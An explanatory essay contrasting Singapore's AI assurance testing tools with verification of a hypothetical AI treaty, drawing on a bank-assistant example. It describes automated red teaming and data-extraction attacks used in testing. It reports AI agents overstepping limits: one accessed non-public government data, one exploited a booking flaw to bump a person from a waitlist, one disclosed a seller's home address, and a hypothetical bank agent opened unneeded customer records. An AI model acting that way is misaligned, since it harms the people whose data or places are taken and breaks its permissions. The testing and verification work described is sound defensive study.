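# Product assurance testing and treaty compliance verification for AI

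## The two activities and the promises they check

Product assurance testing of AI means running tests on an AI application to give customers, business partners or regulators grounds for trusting it. The application's owner usually requests and pays for the tests. Treaty verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement have kept it, including parties that try to hide a breach. It has been part of nuclear and chemical arms control for decades, but for AI it exists almost entirely as proposals from researchers.

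Product assurance testing and treaty compliance verification check different promises, and the party being checked has a different incentive to undermine the check. They are easy to confuse because both can involve testing a model, the tests may well be identical, and people in both fields call their work "verifying". Singapore has built a well-known set of tools and institutions for assurance testing, and some proposals for AI treaties would make the release of a powerful model depend on test results. A reasonable person could therefore suppose, despite these differences, that a country able to do one is most of the way to doing the other.

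### Case A and Case B

In Case A, a bank has built a customer-service assistant on a language model. The assistant can look up account records to answer questions, and the bank has told its customers and its regulator that it will not reveal one customer's data to another. Before launch, the bank hires a testing firm. The testers send the assistant a few thousand messages, including ordinary questions and attempts to trick it into revealing another customer's address or balance. They count the leaks and give the bank a report. The bank can then fix the assistant and test again, delay the launch, or launch anyway and accept the risk.

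Case B is an invented treaty with two rules. States must declare every training run (the computation that produces a model from data) that uses more than 10^27 operations. They may deploy a model on a large scale only if it passes an agreed test for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon.

An AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^12 seconds, or about 29 million days, to complete such a run. A hundred thousand of these chips would take a little over nine months. Faster chips would shorten this, but the run would still be an industrial undertaking that needs a building, a power supply and a large staff.

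The treaty is fictional, but its parts come from the literature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, gives a very similar rule as an example. Developers would have to test frontier models for how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. The compute threshold resembles one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which examines how states could check that nobody's training exceeds an agreed amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart say an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. But they think the field understands AI safety too poorly to say what that would involve, so, partly for convenience,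 they use training compute as a stand-in. Their rule caps training compute, whereas Case B allows runs above the threshold as long as they are declared.

### Five questions about a promise

| Question | Assurance testing (Case A) | Treaty verification (Case B) |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise? | The bank, to its customers and regulator | Each member state, to the others |
| What does it cover? | One application, in the version the bank hands over | Every large training run and every large deployment under the state's control, mentioned or not |
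| Who asks for the check? | Normally the bank; sometimes a buyer or regulator | The other member states, or a body acting for them |
| May the checked party refuse? | Usually yes, at a commercial price | Not without consequences, if the drafters did their work |
| What follows from a bad result? | Repairs, delay, a lost contract, perhaps a regulator's order | A finding, which the other states must then decide how to answer |

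Most of the difficulty comes from what the promise covers. The bank's promise is about an assistant that the testers already have, so they don't need to search for others. Case B also includes a promise about a known model, that it passed the test, but it adds a promise that there are no large training runs other than the declared ones. No test of a declared model can establish that. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into checks on declared uses of computing power and checks that no undeclared uses exist, which they break down further into four subgoals.

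States have failed before to agree on how to verify that something is not happening. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with early 1963, when the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only in how many on-site inspections a year each country would accept. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered two or three. The treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests, which were the tests that inspections were mainly meant to detect.

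Refusing a check also has different consequences in the two cases. A bank that declines to have its assistant tested has broken no promise unless a law or contract requires the test, though its customers may draw their own conclusions. A treaty can make refusal itself a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a checking procedure may never catch the actual offence, because the guilty party can stop cooperating, but that the other parties can then presume the worst, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

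The strength of that presumption depends on how much reason an innocent party has to accept inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Even basic facts, such as where a state keeps its computers and how powerful they are, can reveal other strategic secrets. A state with nothing to hide about its training runs may still want to protect other work at the same site. If honest and dishonest states would both refuse an inspection, a refusal is poor evidence of guilt. A treaty that relies on the presumption therefore needs a check that an honest state could accept.

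The two activities also differ in who might cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume that the parties trying to defeat the checks will be well-resourced states, and suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could each verify that the other was following a bilateral deal. The bank has less incentive to cheat, and no intelligence service to help it deceive the testers. It will suffer if the assistant leaks, so it has some reason to want accurate results. But a firm in a hurry may want a clean report more than an accurate one, and it can choose which version to submit.

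### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

People who work on product standards classify checks by the checker's relation to the product. Tests of the assistant by the bank's own engineers are first-party checks. If the bank had bought the assistant from a software vendor, the bank's tests would be second-party checks, because the bank is a user with an interest in the result. Tests by an independent firm are third-party checks. The firm is still a third party if the bank pays it, though a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to keep the client happy.

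The same scheme fits a treaty, though imperfectly. A state's declaration of its own training runs is a first-party check. A rival that sends inspectors or studies satellite pictures of data centres is a second party with a strong interest in the result. An international inspectorate, like the one that nuclear non-proliferation relies on, would be the third party. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, but concedes that a third party that everyone trusts may be hard to find. It finds checks built into computing hardware attractive partly because they depend less on an auditor.

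Four words for the check itself get mixed up constantly.

*Testing* means applying a set procedure to a thing and recording what happens. Suppose the testers in Case A make 3,000 attempts to extract data and see no leak. By a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of attempts), they can be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below 0.1%. The figure holds only for attempts of the same kind against the same version of the assistant, so it doesn't cover an attack the testers didn't think of or the version the bank installs the following month.

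An *audit* compares an organisation's records and conduct with a list of requirements. An auditor at the bank would ask who may change the assistant's instructions, whether anyone reads the complaints, and whether staff ran the tests the bank's policy requires. An audit may include testing, but much of the work is reading documents and interviewing people.

*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets a stated set of requirements. The certifier bases this statement on tests and audits. A certificate normally has an expiry date and a scope, which readers should check first.

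*Verification* has two meanings, and they are far enough apart to need separate treatment.

### Verifying a claim and detecting a breach

In product assurance, to verify is to confirm a particular claim with evidence. The word has this sense in the name of AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for testing AI applications. The owner chooses the system, starts the process, and claims that the system has certain properties. The tests and accompanying documents either support that claim or fail to.

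In arms control, verification means finding out whether someone has broken the rules. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, "typically by detecting violations". The party being checked may strongly prefer that nobody examine its claim.

Some definitions of verification cover both activities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes verification generally as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Its examples include the size of a developer's computing resources, which is a matter for arms controllers, and whether a developer carried out safety tests it had voluntarily announced, which is close to ordinary assurance. A reader who knows only the broad definition could easily overestimate what an assurance tool can detect.

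The Board lists three uses for verification: to detect breaches, to deter them, and to let compliant parties demonstrate their compliance. Deterrence also depends on how much a state loses when it is caught, which verification alone can't determine. Suppose a state gains G from an undetected breach, and the others detect breaches with probability p. If they detect the breach, the state keeps none of the gain and suffers a loss L. On this very simple model, the state expects to benefit from cheating as long as (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so deterrence requires p to be above G / (G + L). If the loss equals the gain, the others must detect more than half of all breaches. If the loss is nine times the gain, one in ten is enough. If L is zero, only certain detection will deter the state.

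Verification raises p, while L depends on enforcement, which is a separate step with separate decision-makers. The response to a violation could be sanctions, loss of access to chips, withdrawal from the treaty by the other parties, or nothing. Scher and Thiergart therefore leave enforcement outside the scope of their study. The same division exists in Case A, where the testing firm reports the leaks but cannot stop the launch.

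Some hardware could both verify compliance and enforce it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that states can withhold computing equipment from one another, so a system for verifying its use could also be used to enforce rules. It adds that some verification technology could prevent violations outright. A chip that reports what it has been running is a verification device, but if it can also stop prohibited work, it becomes an enforcement device, and whoever controls it can halt computing inside another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues advise caution with mechanisms that serve both purposes, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The caution seems right, if only because a state that fears having its chips shut off has one more reason to refuse verification.

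Neither verification nor enforcement shows whether the rule was a good one. Baker and colleagues observe that showing a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain mark on a risk test, does not establish that the threshold or the test addresses the danger that worried people. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its assistant can keep every secret and still give customers bad advice.

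### Reaching firms through states

A treaty binds the states that join it. The companies that train most large models would not be parties to Case B, so the treaty alone would not give inspectors the right to enter their data centres. Each state would have to pass domestic rules requiring companies to report their large training runs, keep records and admit inspectors.

Once such rules exist, an undeclared run could mean that a firm deceived its own government, that the government knew and kept quiet, or that the government ordered the run itself. Other states would want to know which, because a government that was deceived can help with the investigation, while one that took part in the deception will obstruct it. Scher and Thiergart set their analysis in a future where states are closely involved in the largest AI projects, so they plan for the harder cases.

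The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines one way of connecting the levels. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. This check works less well where the developer owns its data centres, or where the supplier answers to the government that wants to cheat.

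The much more modest arrangements that governments are now discussing also depend on domestic law. China and the United States have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other.

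### AI agreements in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known AI agreement gives one state the right to inspect another's models, chips or data centres. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), only the European Union had ratified it by September, and it had not entered into force.

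The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor who examines a company's own controls is doing third-party checking, as in Case A. No other state is a party to the accord, so it gives foreign governments no right to see anything.

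On 25 and 26 September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly the same, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions declarations, inspections, or limits on training or deployment. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that the two sides had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

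By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, said communication had so far depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in a speech that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would be of some use to a future Case B, whose parties would have to agree on a test, but two governments can compare methods for years without either letting the other test a model.

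Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. At the regional summit there, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

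The meeting did yield a promise between states. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how testing models could do this, because whether an officer made a decision or merely pressed a button is a fact about the chain of command, and a state could break the promise with software that passes every test.

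In November, Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in a different sort of agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains. According to VOA, the signatories will work together to combat the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect infrastructure such as ports and energy networks. These commitments are directed at outsiders. VOA mentions no limit on what the signatories themselves may train, so there is nothing of the Case B kind to verify.

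The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the plenary as a way to build political support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The same article notes that California law and the EU's AI Act place binding duties on AI developers, while the US federal process remains voluntary. California and the EU apply these rules to companies within their jurisdiction, but the rules give a rival state no way to check whether those companies comply.

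Observers disagree about how much further Washington and Beijing could go. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the two countries might be willing to make more safety commitments if each could check that the other was keeping its own.

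## How Singapore tests AI applications

Singapore's government offers free tools for the kind of testing that the bank in Case A paid for. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency in charge of the telecoms and media industries, writes most of the guidance, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains the software. Companies use both voluntarily.

AI Verify is a checklist of good management practices, plus software that tests older kinds of AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. People often use the name for all of Singapore's AI testing tools and guides, including Project Moonshot and the Starter Kits. Project Moonshot is separate software for testing language-model applications. IMDA's two Starter Kits are written guides to planning and running tests. The January 2026 kit covers language-model applications, and the October 2026 kit covers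 AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

### AI Verify's checklist and software

The checklist starts from 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and a last one covering inclusive growth and social and environmental well-being. For each principle, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists outcomes that a company should achieve, processes for achieving each outcome, and evidence that the company carried out each process. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that users receive accessible information about the system's purpose, limits and risks. One process for achieving this is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

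An auditor at the bank could confirm in a few minutes that such a policy exists. To find out whether staff follow it, the auditor would have to look at what customers see, which this check doesn't require. A company can also fill in the checklist without an auditor.

The 106 checks are spread unevenly across the principles. Safety has 17, transparency has 15 and explainability has one. The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, a page of software documentation, gives a total of 85, perhaps because it predates the May 2025 update that extended the checklist to generative AI.

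The software's user first lays out the pages of the report, choosing for instance a bar chart of fairness results, and those choices determine which tests the software runs. The user then loads the model as a saved file, along with test data. The standard templates include technical tests for the principles of fairness, explainability and robustness. For a loan-scoring model, a fairness test might compare how often the model rejects creditworthy applicants from different groups. A robustness test might alter the inputs slightly and count how many decisions change, and an explainability test might estimate which inputs most influenced a score.

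These are black-box tests even though the owner has handed over the entire model file, because the software only feeds data into the model and examines the output. The results describe that file, and a reader has to take the owner's word that the same model is making decisions about real customers.

The bank in Case A would get little from these technical tests. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI Verify software is for traditional AI, and Project Moonshot is for applications built on language models.

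### Project Moonshot

Moonshot, launched in May 2024, can test an application without the model file. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* instructs the user to select the network address where the application accepts requests, enter an access key and choose the tests. The bank could therefore test its assistant even if it rented the underlying language model from another company and never had the file.

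Moonshot runs two kinds of test. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or requests with a rule for scoring the responses. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a true-or-false statement that nasi lemak is an Indian rice dish with braised chicken. It is a Malay dish, so an application that answers "true" loses a mark. The ready-made sets vary widely in size. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists 276 questions about Singapore, 25 requests for legal advice and 198,884 prompts for eliciting toxic language.

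One set of 100 prompts tests whether an application responds without helping or encouraging someone to make weapons of mass destruction or high-yield explosives. A model with detailed knowledge of pathogens could earn a high grade by refusing every request. Verifying the treaty in Case B requires a dangerous-capability test, which measures what the model could do if its refusals failed or its owner removed them.

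The second kind of test is red teaming, in which people or programs adapt their attacks to the application's responses. In automated red teaming, a language model writes an attack, sends it to the application and scores the reply. It then rewrites the attack and tries again until the application breaks its own safety rules or the testers stop. The program can gradually steer a long conversation towards a forbidden subject, whereas testers running a benchmark usually ask each question once.

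The testing firm Prism Eval did this kind of red teaming on Changi Airport's visitor chatbot, using its own software to attack the chatbot in six areas, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. The software kept refining its prompts based on how unsafe or misleading the replies were.

### Testing the bank's assistant with the January kit

The bank's first job is to choose its risks. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) offers five:

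- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are attempts to talk an application out of its safety rules

IMDA suggests listing the ways people will use the application and asking which risks arise in each. The bank should then decide which risks are serious, for example because a failure could break the law or damage its reputation. The bank's assistant is open to the public, accepts free text and connects to account records, and IMDA counts each of these as a reason for more concern. Data leakage and adversarial prompts would be the main risks. Wrong answers about fees would matter too. Bias in decisions would be a minor issue unless the assistant also recommended who should get a loan.

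IMDA advises a simple test even for risks that look minor, but the bank decides, and nobody has to test for a risk it leaves out. An owner can also add risks, as the company Fourtitude did when it tested a customer-service chatbot with the testing firm Dynamo AI. The AI Verify Foundation reports that they covered four of the kit's risks and added religious, royal, political and racial sensitivities. Fourtitude has public-sector clients in Malaysia, where an offensive answer about royalty could cause serious trouble, and a general-purpose benchmark is unlikely to cover that risk.

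Next, the bank sets a pass mark. IMDA wants this done before testing, so that nobody adjusts the mark to fit the results. It recommends zero failures for known examples of the worst outputs, such as illegal content. Where no absolute standard exists, an organisation can compare the application with human staff, competing products, an earlier version or the underlying model.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. An application could therefore give 80 unsafe responses and pass, though agencies must investigate any failure in a high-stakes category. A sensible bank would allow no leaks in Case A, because a 95% pass mark would let its assistant leak data in 150 of the 3,000 extraction attempts.

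IMDA also lets organisations revise the mark after testing. They can tighten it if the failures do more harm than expected, or lower it if they can justify doing so, for instance because staff will check the answers before customers see them. This flexibility is reasonable, but readers of the final report need to know whether the bank changed the mark.

The testing firm then builds the test set with help from bank staff who know the accounts system and the customers. No public benchmark can replace it for data leakage, as IMDA acknowledges, because the secrets differ from one application to the next. Moonshot's 100 ready-made privacy prompts can check how an application handles common kinds of sensitive information, but they contain nothing about this bank's records.

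Testers could fill a copy of the bank's system with invented customers. They would know every address and balance in it, and a leak would harm no real person. They could write requests from honest customers, confused customers and fraudsters, in plain and misspelled English, and use another language model to produce variations. They would also include legitimate requests, such as a customer asking for her own balance. IMDA's leakage tests also measure helpfulness, because an assistant that refuses every request would leak nothing.

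IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort where the stakes are higher. The kit wrongly gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 independent attempts have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 attempts.

The testing firm does most of the testing, within the access the bank grants. In output testing, the firm sends messages to the complete assistant and reads the replies, much as a customer would. In component testing, it examines the parts separately: the filter that screens incoming messages, the standing instructions to the model, the search through the bank's documents, the model itself, and the filter on outgoing replies.

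Suppose the complete assistant leaks nothing, but leaks 200 times when the testers switch off the outgoing filter. The bank would learn that its protection against leaks depends almost entirely on the filter, and that any change to the filter needs a new test. Output testing alone would not have revealed this. The testers should also repeat at least some of the prompts, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

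Testers then have to score thousands of replies. A simple program can search them for the invented addresses. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses replies that describe a house without giving its address. A second language model can judge such replies against written criteria, which testers call "LLM-as-a-judge".

IMDA warns that such a judge may score the same reply inconsistently, prefer long answers or share the weaknesses of the application it is judging. It recommends that human experts check a sample of the scores. Suppose they find that the judge catches 80% of real leaks. If the judge then finds no leaks in 3,000 attempts, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 0.125%, rather than the 0.1% that a perfect judge would support.

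Some answers are partly right, and for these IMDA recommends breaking the reply into separate claims and calculating two scores:

- precision = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the reply
- completeness = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the expected answer

Suppose a full answer about overdraft fees contains six facts. The assistant makes four claims, of which three are accurate. Its precision is 75% and its completeness is 50%. The bank has to decide which matters more, since a customer can ask about a missing fact but may act on a false one.

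After the tests, the testing firm compares the results with the pass mark, estimates their uncertainty and looks for patterns in the failures. It gives its report to the bank, which decides what to do next. The firm has real influence over the questions and the scoring, but the bank chooses which risks to test, how much access to give the firm and what the pass mark is. The bank can also keep the report private unless a law or contract requires disclosure.

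### What the October kit adds for agents

Suppose the bank upgrades the assistant so that it can block lost cards and change customers' addresses. It is now an agent, and testers need to check more than its replies. A customer asks it to change her address. It opens four other customers' records because they share her surname, then changes her address correctly and sends a polite confirmation. A test of only the final result would miss the access to the other records and count this as a success.

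IMDA launched its kit for testing AI agents on 14 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports three earlier incidents that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described at the launch. An experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Another agent, told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone from the waiting list. A Meta agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

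Testers who follow the kit examine which tools an agent used, what information it looked up, what decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. They also check whether it can take wrong or unauthorised actions, and whether the safeguards work. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* describes this as testing the agent's whole trajectory. The process has four steps: identify risks, design realistic tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

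The logs would show the problem with the bank's agent if the bank's system logged each record the agent opened. The testers might then find that the agent had permission to read every account when it needed only one. That is a fault in the bank's access controls, and a safer language model would not fix it. Testers also need a copy of the bank's system where the agent can make mistakes without blocking a real customer's card.

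The new kit extends IMDA's January 2026 governance framework for agents, which called for testing how accurately an agent carries out tasks, whether it follows policy and how it uses tools. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI contributed to the kit. Like the January kit, it is mainly for use before deployment (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026), although monitoring continues afterwards.

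### The 2025 pilot

Much of the January kit's practical advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran in the first half of 2025. They brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist firms that test them. About half were in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the rules for the pilot. Each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model and be already in use or in preparation for use. An outside organisation had to test the application itself, not only the underlying model. The testers were to carry out technical tests, leaving reviews of paperwork and management to others.

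Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served people inside an organisation and five served the public. The 17 came from ten industries, and in 12 of them a person remained involved in the workflow. The pilot therefore provides more evidence about tools for staff than about public chatbots that work without supervision. This mix of applications may be one reason why data disclosure, the main worry in Case A, was a priority for only three applications in the report's chart, compared with 15 for inaccuracy.

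Testers rarely used ready-made benchmark data, except to check content safety in public-facing applications. A general benchmark can test whether a chatbot produces hate speech, but it contains no correct answers about a company's internal documents. Testers mostly needed data made for the specific application, and 13 of the 17 pilot projects reported trouble finding or generating it. Ready-made collections such as Moonshot's therefore cover only part of what a company like the bank in Case A needs.

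At Changi General Hospital, the application read medical reports, extracted the key facts and recommended a schedule of follow-up examinations. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with what a human expert considered correct. It then added two checks, both run by ordinary computer scripts, so they did not depend on a language model's judgement. One tested the extracted facts alone and could catch a missed polyp. The other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and compared the result with the application's recommendation, which could catch a wrong schedule even when the application had found every polyp.

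Banks also took part. PwC tested Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients. PwC measured how often the drafts contained invented or contradictory statements, and how similar they were when the tool received the same inputs twice.

Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions caused difficulties in five of the 17 cases, although the clients had volunteered. Across the pilot, such restrictions affected testers' access to data, to the instructions given to the model and even to the application. In four cases, testers lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, which would be a bigger problem when testing agents.

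Scoring relied heavily on both people and language models. One was used in thirteen projects and the other in fourteen, but the report's text and table differ on which was which. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, because agreeing on what to test had taken much of the time. Two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

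IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how companies test, so they did not ask for the test results. The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test live applications within a few weeks, but it can't be used to calculate a pass rate or judge whether the 17 applications were safe.

### The proposed international standard

If every company builds its own test, two companies' results are hard to compare. To reduce this problem, Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international document on assessing the quality and safety of generative AI systems that take and produce text. It would cover benchmarks, red teaming, and how to analyse and document the results. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a government press release, calls it the first international standard of its kind. EnterpriseSG also says it builds on AI Verify and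 the January Starter Kit.

The project is still at an early stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of work to September 2025. Experts were due to discuss the proposal at a committee meeting in Singapore in April 2026. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* lists it as a newly registered project for which a working group has prepared a draft. ISO also classes it as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that may not be ready for a full international standard.

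A shared method would make it easier for two laboratories to run the same test and check whether their results match. The parties to Case B would need at least that. They would still have to negotiate a common pass mark, and a laboratory can follow the method correctly on a model that nobody intends to deploy.

### What a good result entitles a reader to believe

When an application meets a zero-failure threshold for illegal content, IMDA takes this to show only that the developer has, to the best of its knowledge, dealt with the known cases in the benchmark. The application may still produce such content in unusual cases, because the underlying model's output involves chance. Red teaming finds some of the problems that the benchmark's designers did not anticipate.

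IMDA also rejects a single baseline for all applications, because a made-up fact that does little harm in a poem may do a great deal in a medical chatbot. Each organisation sets its own pass mark, so a customer learns very little from a "pass" unless the bank also discloses the mark and whether it changed after the tests.

Test results also become outdated, sometimes even when the bank changes nothing, because the company that supplies the language model may replace it with a new version. IMDA recommends retesting after changes and monitoring after launch. Similarly, the foundation's accreditation of testing firms covers an agreed scope at the time of assessment and excludes later changes.

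A good test result does not amount to official approval. Since July 2025, companies have been able to arrange tests through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the pilot's successor, and Singapore's regulators may observe. The AI Verify Foundation tells participants not to expect regulatory certainty from taking part, even when a regulator is involved.

After a clean test, the bank could honestly tell its customers that an outside firm had tried 3,000 times to extract other people's data from a specific version of the assistant, on specific dates, and had found no leak. Customers who trusted that the bank had submitted the version they were using would have good reason to think that similar attacks rarely succeed. They would have learned nothing about the bank's other chatbots, which the firm did not test.

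## What checking an AI treaty requires

The states in Case B would need to know about models that nobody submitted for testing as well as the submitted ones. Baker and colleagues based their four subgoals for this work on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency tries to establish that a state's declaration is both correct (everything in it is true) and complete (it leaves nothing out). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's methods could apply to AI.

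The parties would have to declare more than the text of Case B requires. Its first rule covers only training runs above 10^27 operations, but an outsider can't confirm that a state declared them all without knowing what its other chips were doing. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, anyone who owns or uses a large cluster of AI chips declares the cluster and all the large jobs it ran, including those unrelated to AI. These declarations would contain data, code and model weights (the numbers that training produces), which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The scheme therefore relies on technology that lets inspectors run agreed checks on this material without reading it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, likewise argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. Cluster locations are less sensitive, and even the United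 States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Four things to establish

The four subgoals are to confirm that:

- 1.A: the declared uses of compute happened as described
- 1.B: those uses comply with the treaty
- 2.A: the declared facilities did no large undeclared work
- 2.B: there are no large undeclared facilities

These are enough because any large computation in the state ran either at a declared facility or at a hidden one, and 2.B rules out hidden facilities. At a declared facility, the state either declared the computation or left it out, and 2.A rules out omissions. 1.A then rules out a false description of the declared computation, and 1.B establishes that the computation was within the rules. In practice, inspectors would be less than certain of each step, and so of the conclusion.

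Case B contains two promises, and each subgoal means something different for each of them.

| Subgoal | Declare every training run above 10^27 operations | Deploy widely only models that passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: accurate declarations | Work described as weather forecasting was not really training | The model that serves the public is the one the state declared |
| 1.B: compliant uses | Runs declared as below the threshold are below it, and no two of them are halves of a larger run | The declared model passes the dangerous-capability test |
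| 2.A: no undeclared work at known facilities | Known chips did no secret training in their spare time | Known chips are not also serving an untested model |
| 2.B: no hidden facilities | No hidden cluster trained a large model | No hidden cluster is serving an untested model |

A firm could split a training run in two so that each half stays below the treaty's compute threshold. For example, it could train a model with 6 × 10^26 operations, stop, and start a "new" run of the same size from the resulting weights. Together, the two runs would exceed the threshold. If the firm declares both accurately, inspectors can see that the second began where the first ended. The treaty's drafters would have to specify whether that counts as one run.

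The dangerous-capability test appears in only one of the table's eight entries, and even there it depends on accurate declarations. If a state's data centres serve a stronger model under the same name as the declared one, a laboratory can correctly pass the declared model while the state is in breach. The test may also be poor. The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a 2026 restatement of Scher and Thiergart's analysis, notes that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

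### The easiest way to cheat

Suppose the inspectors in Case B have a 0.6 probability of catching a false description of declared work, 0.9 for a declared but prohibited use, 0.5 for undeclared work at a known facility, and 0.3 for a hidden facility. A state that wants to cheat needs only one method. If it knows these odds, it will build a hidden facility, so the chance of detection is 0.3. Better capability tests might raise the 0.9 to 0.99, but the chance of catching this state would still be 0.3, because it would not submit its secret model for testing.

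Raising the probability of detecting a hidden facility from 0.3 to 0.5 would help a great deal. In the simple deterrence model described earlier, a probability of 0.3 deters a state only if it would lose more than about 2.3 times as much if caught as it hoped to gain. At 0.5, the loss need only be larger than the hoped-for gain. Improving the search for hidden facilities beyond 0.5 would achieve nothing by itself, because the state would switch to undeclared work at a known facility.

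Baker and colleagues present this weakest-link result as an approximation. A secret data centre is expensive, so a state might accept a higher chance of being caught in exchange for a cheaper method. It could also combine small violations, for example by doing 6 × 10^26 operations of a run in spare time at known facilities and another 6 × 10^26 at a hidden one. Together these would break the rule, though neither would alone. If the two checks worked independently, and were as good at catching half a violation as a whole one, inspectors would catch the state 65% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.7). However, half a violation is easier to hide, so splitting the run may still help the state.

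Their remedy is a safety margin. The parties halve the threshold each time the framework splits a goal in two. Two rounds of splitting produce four subgoals, so the inspectors in Case B would look for anything above 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If a run of more than 10^27 operations is divided among four methods of cheating, at least one of them must exceed that figure.

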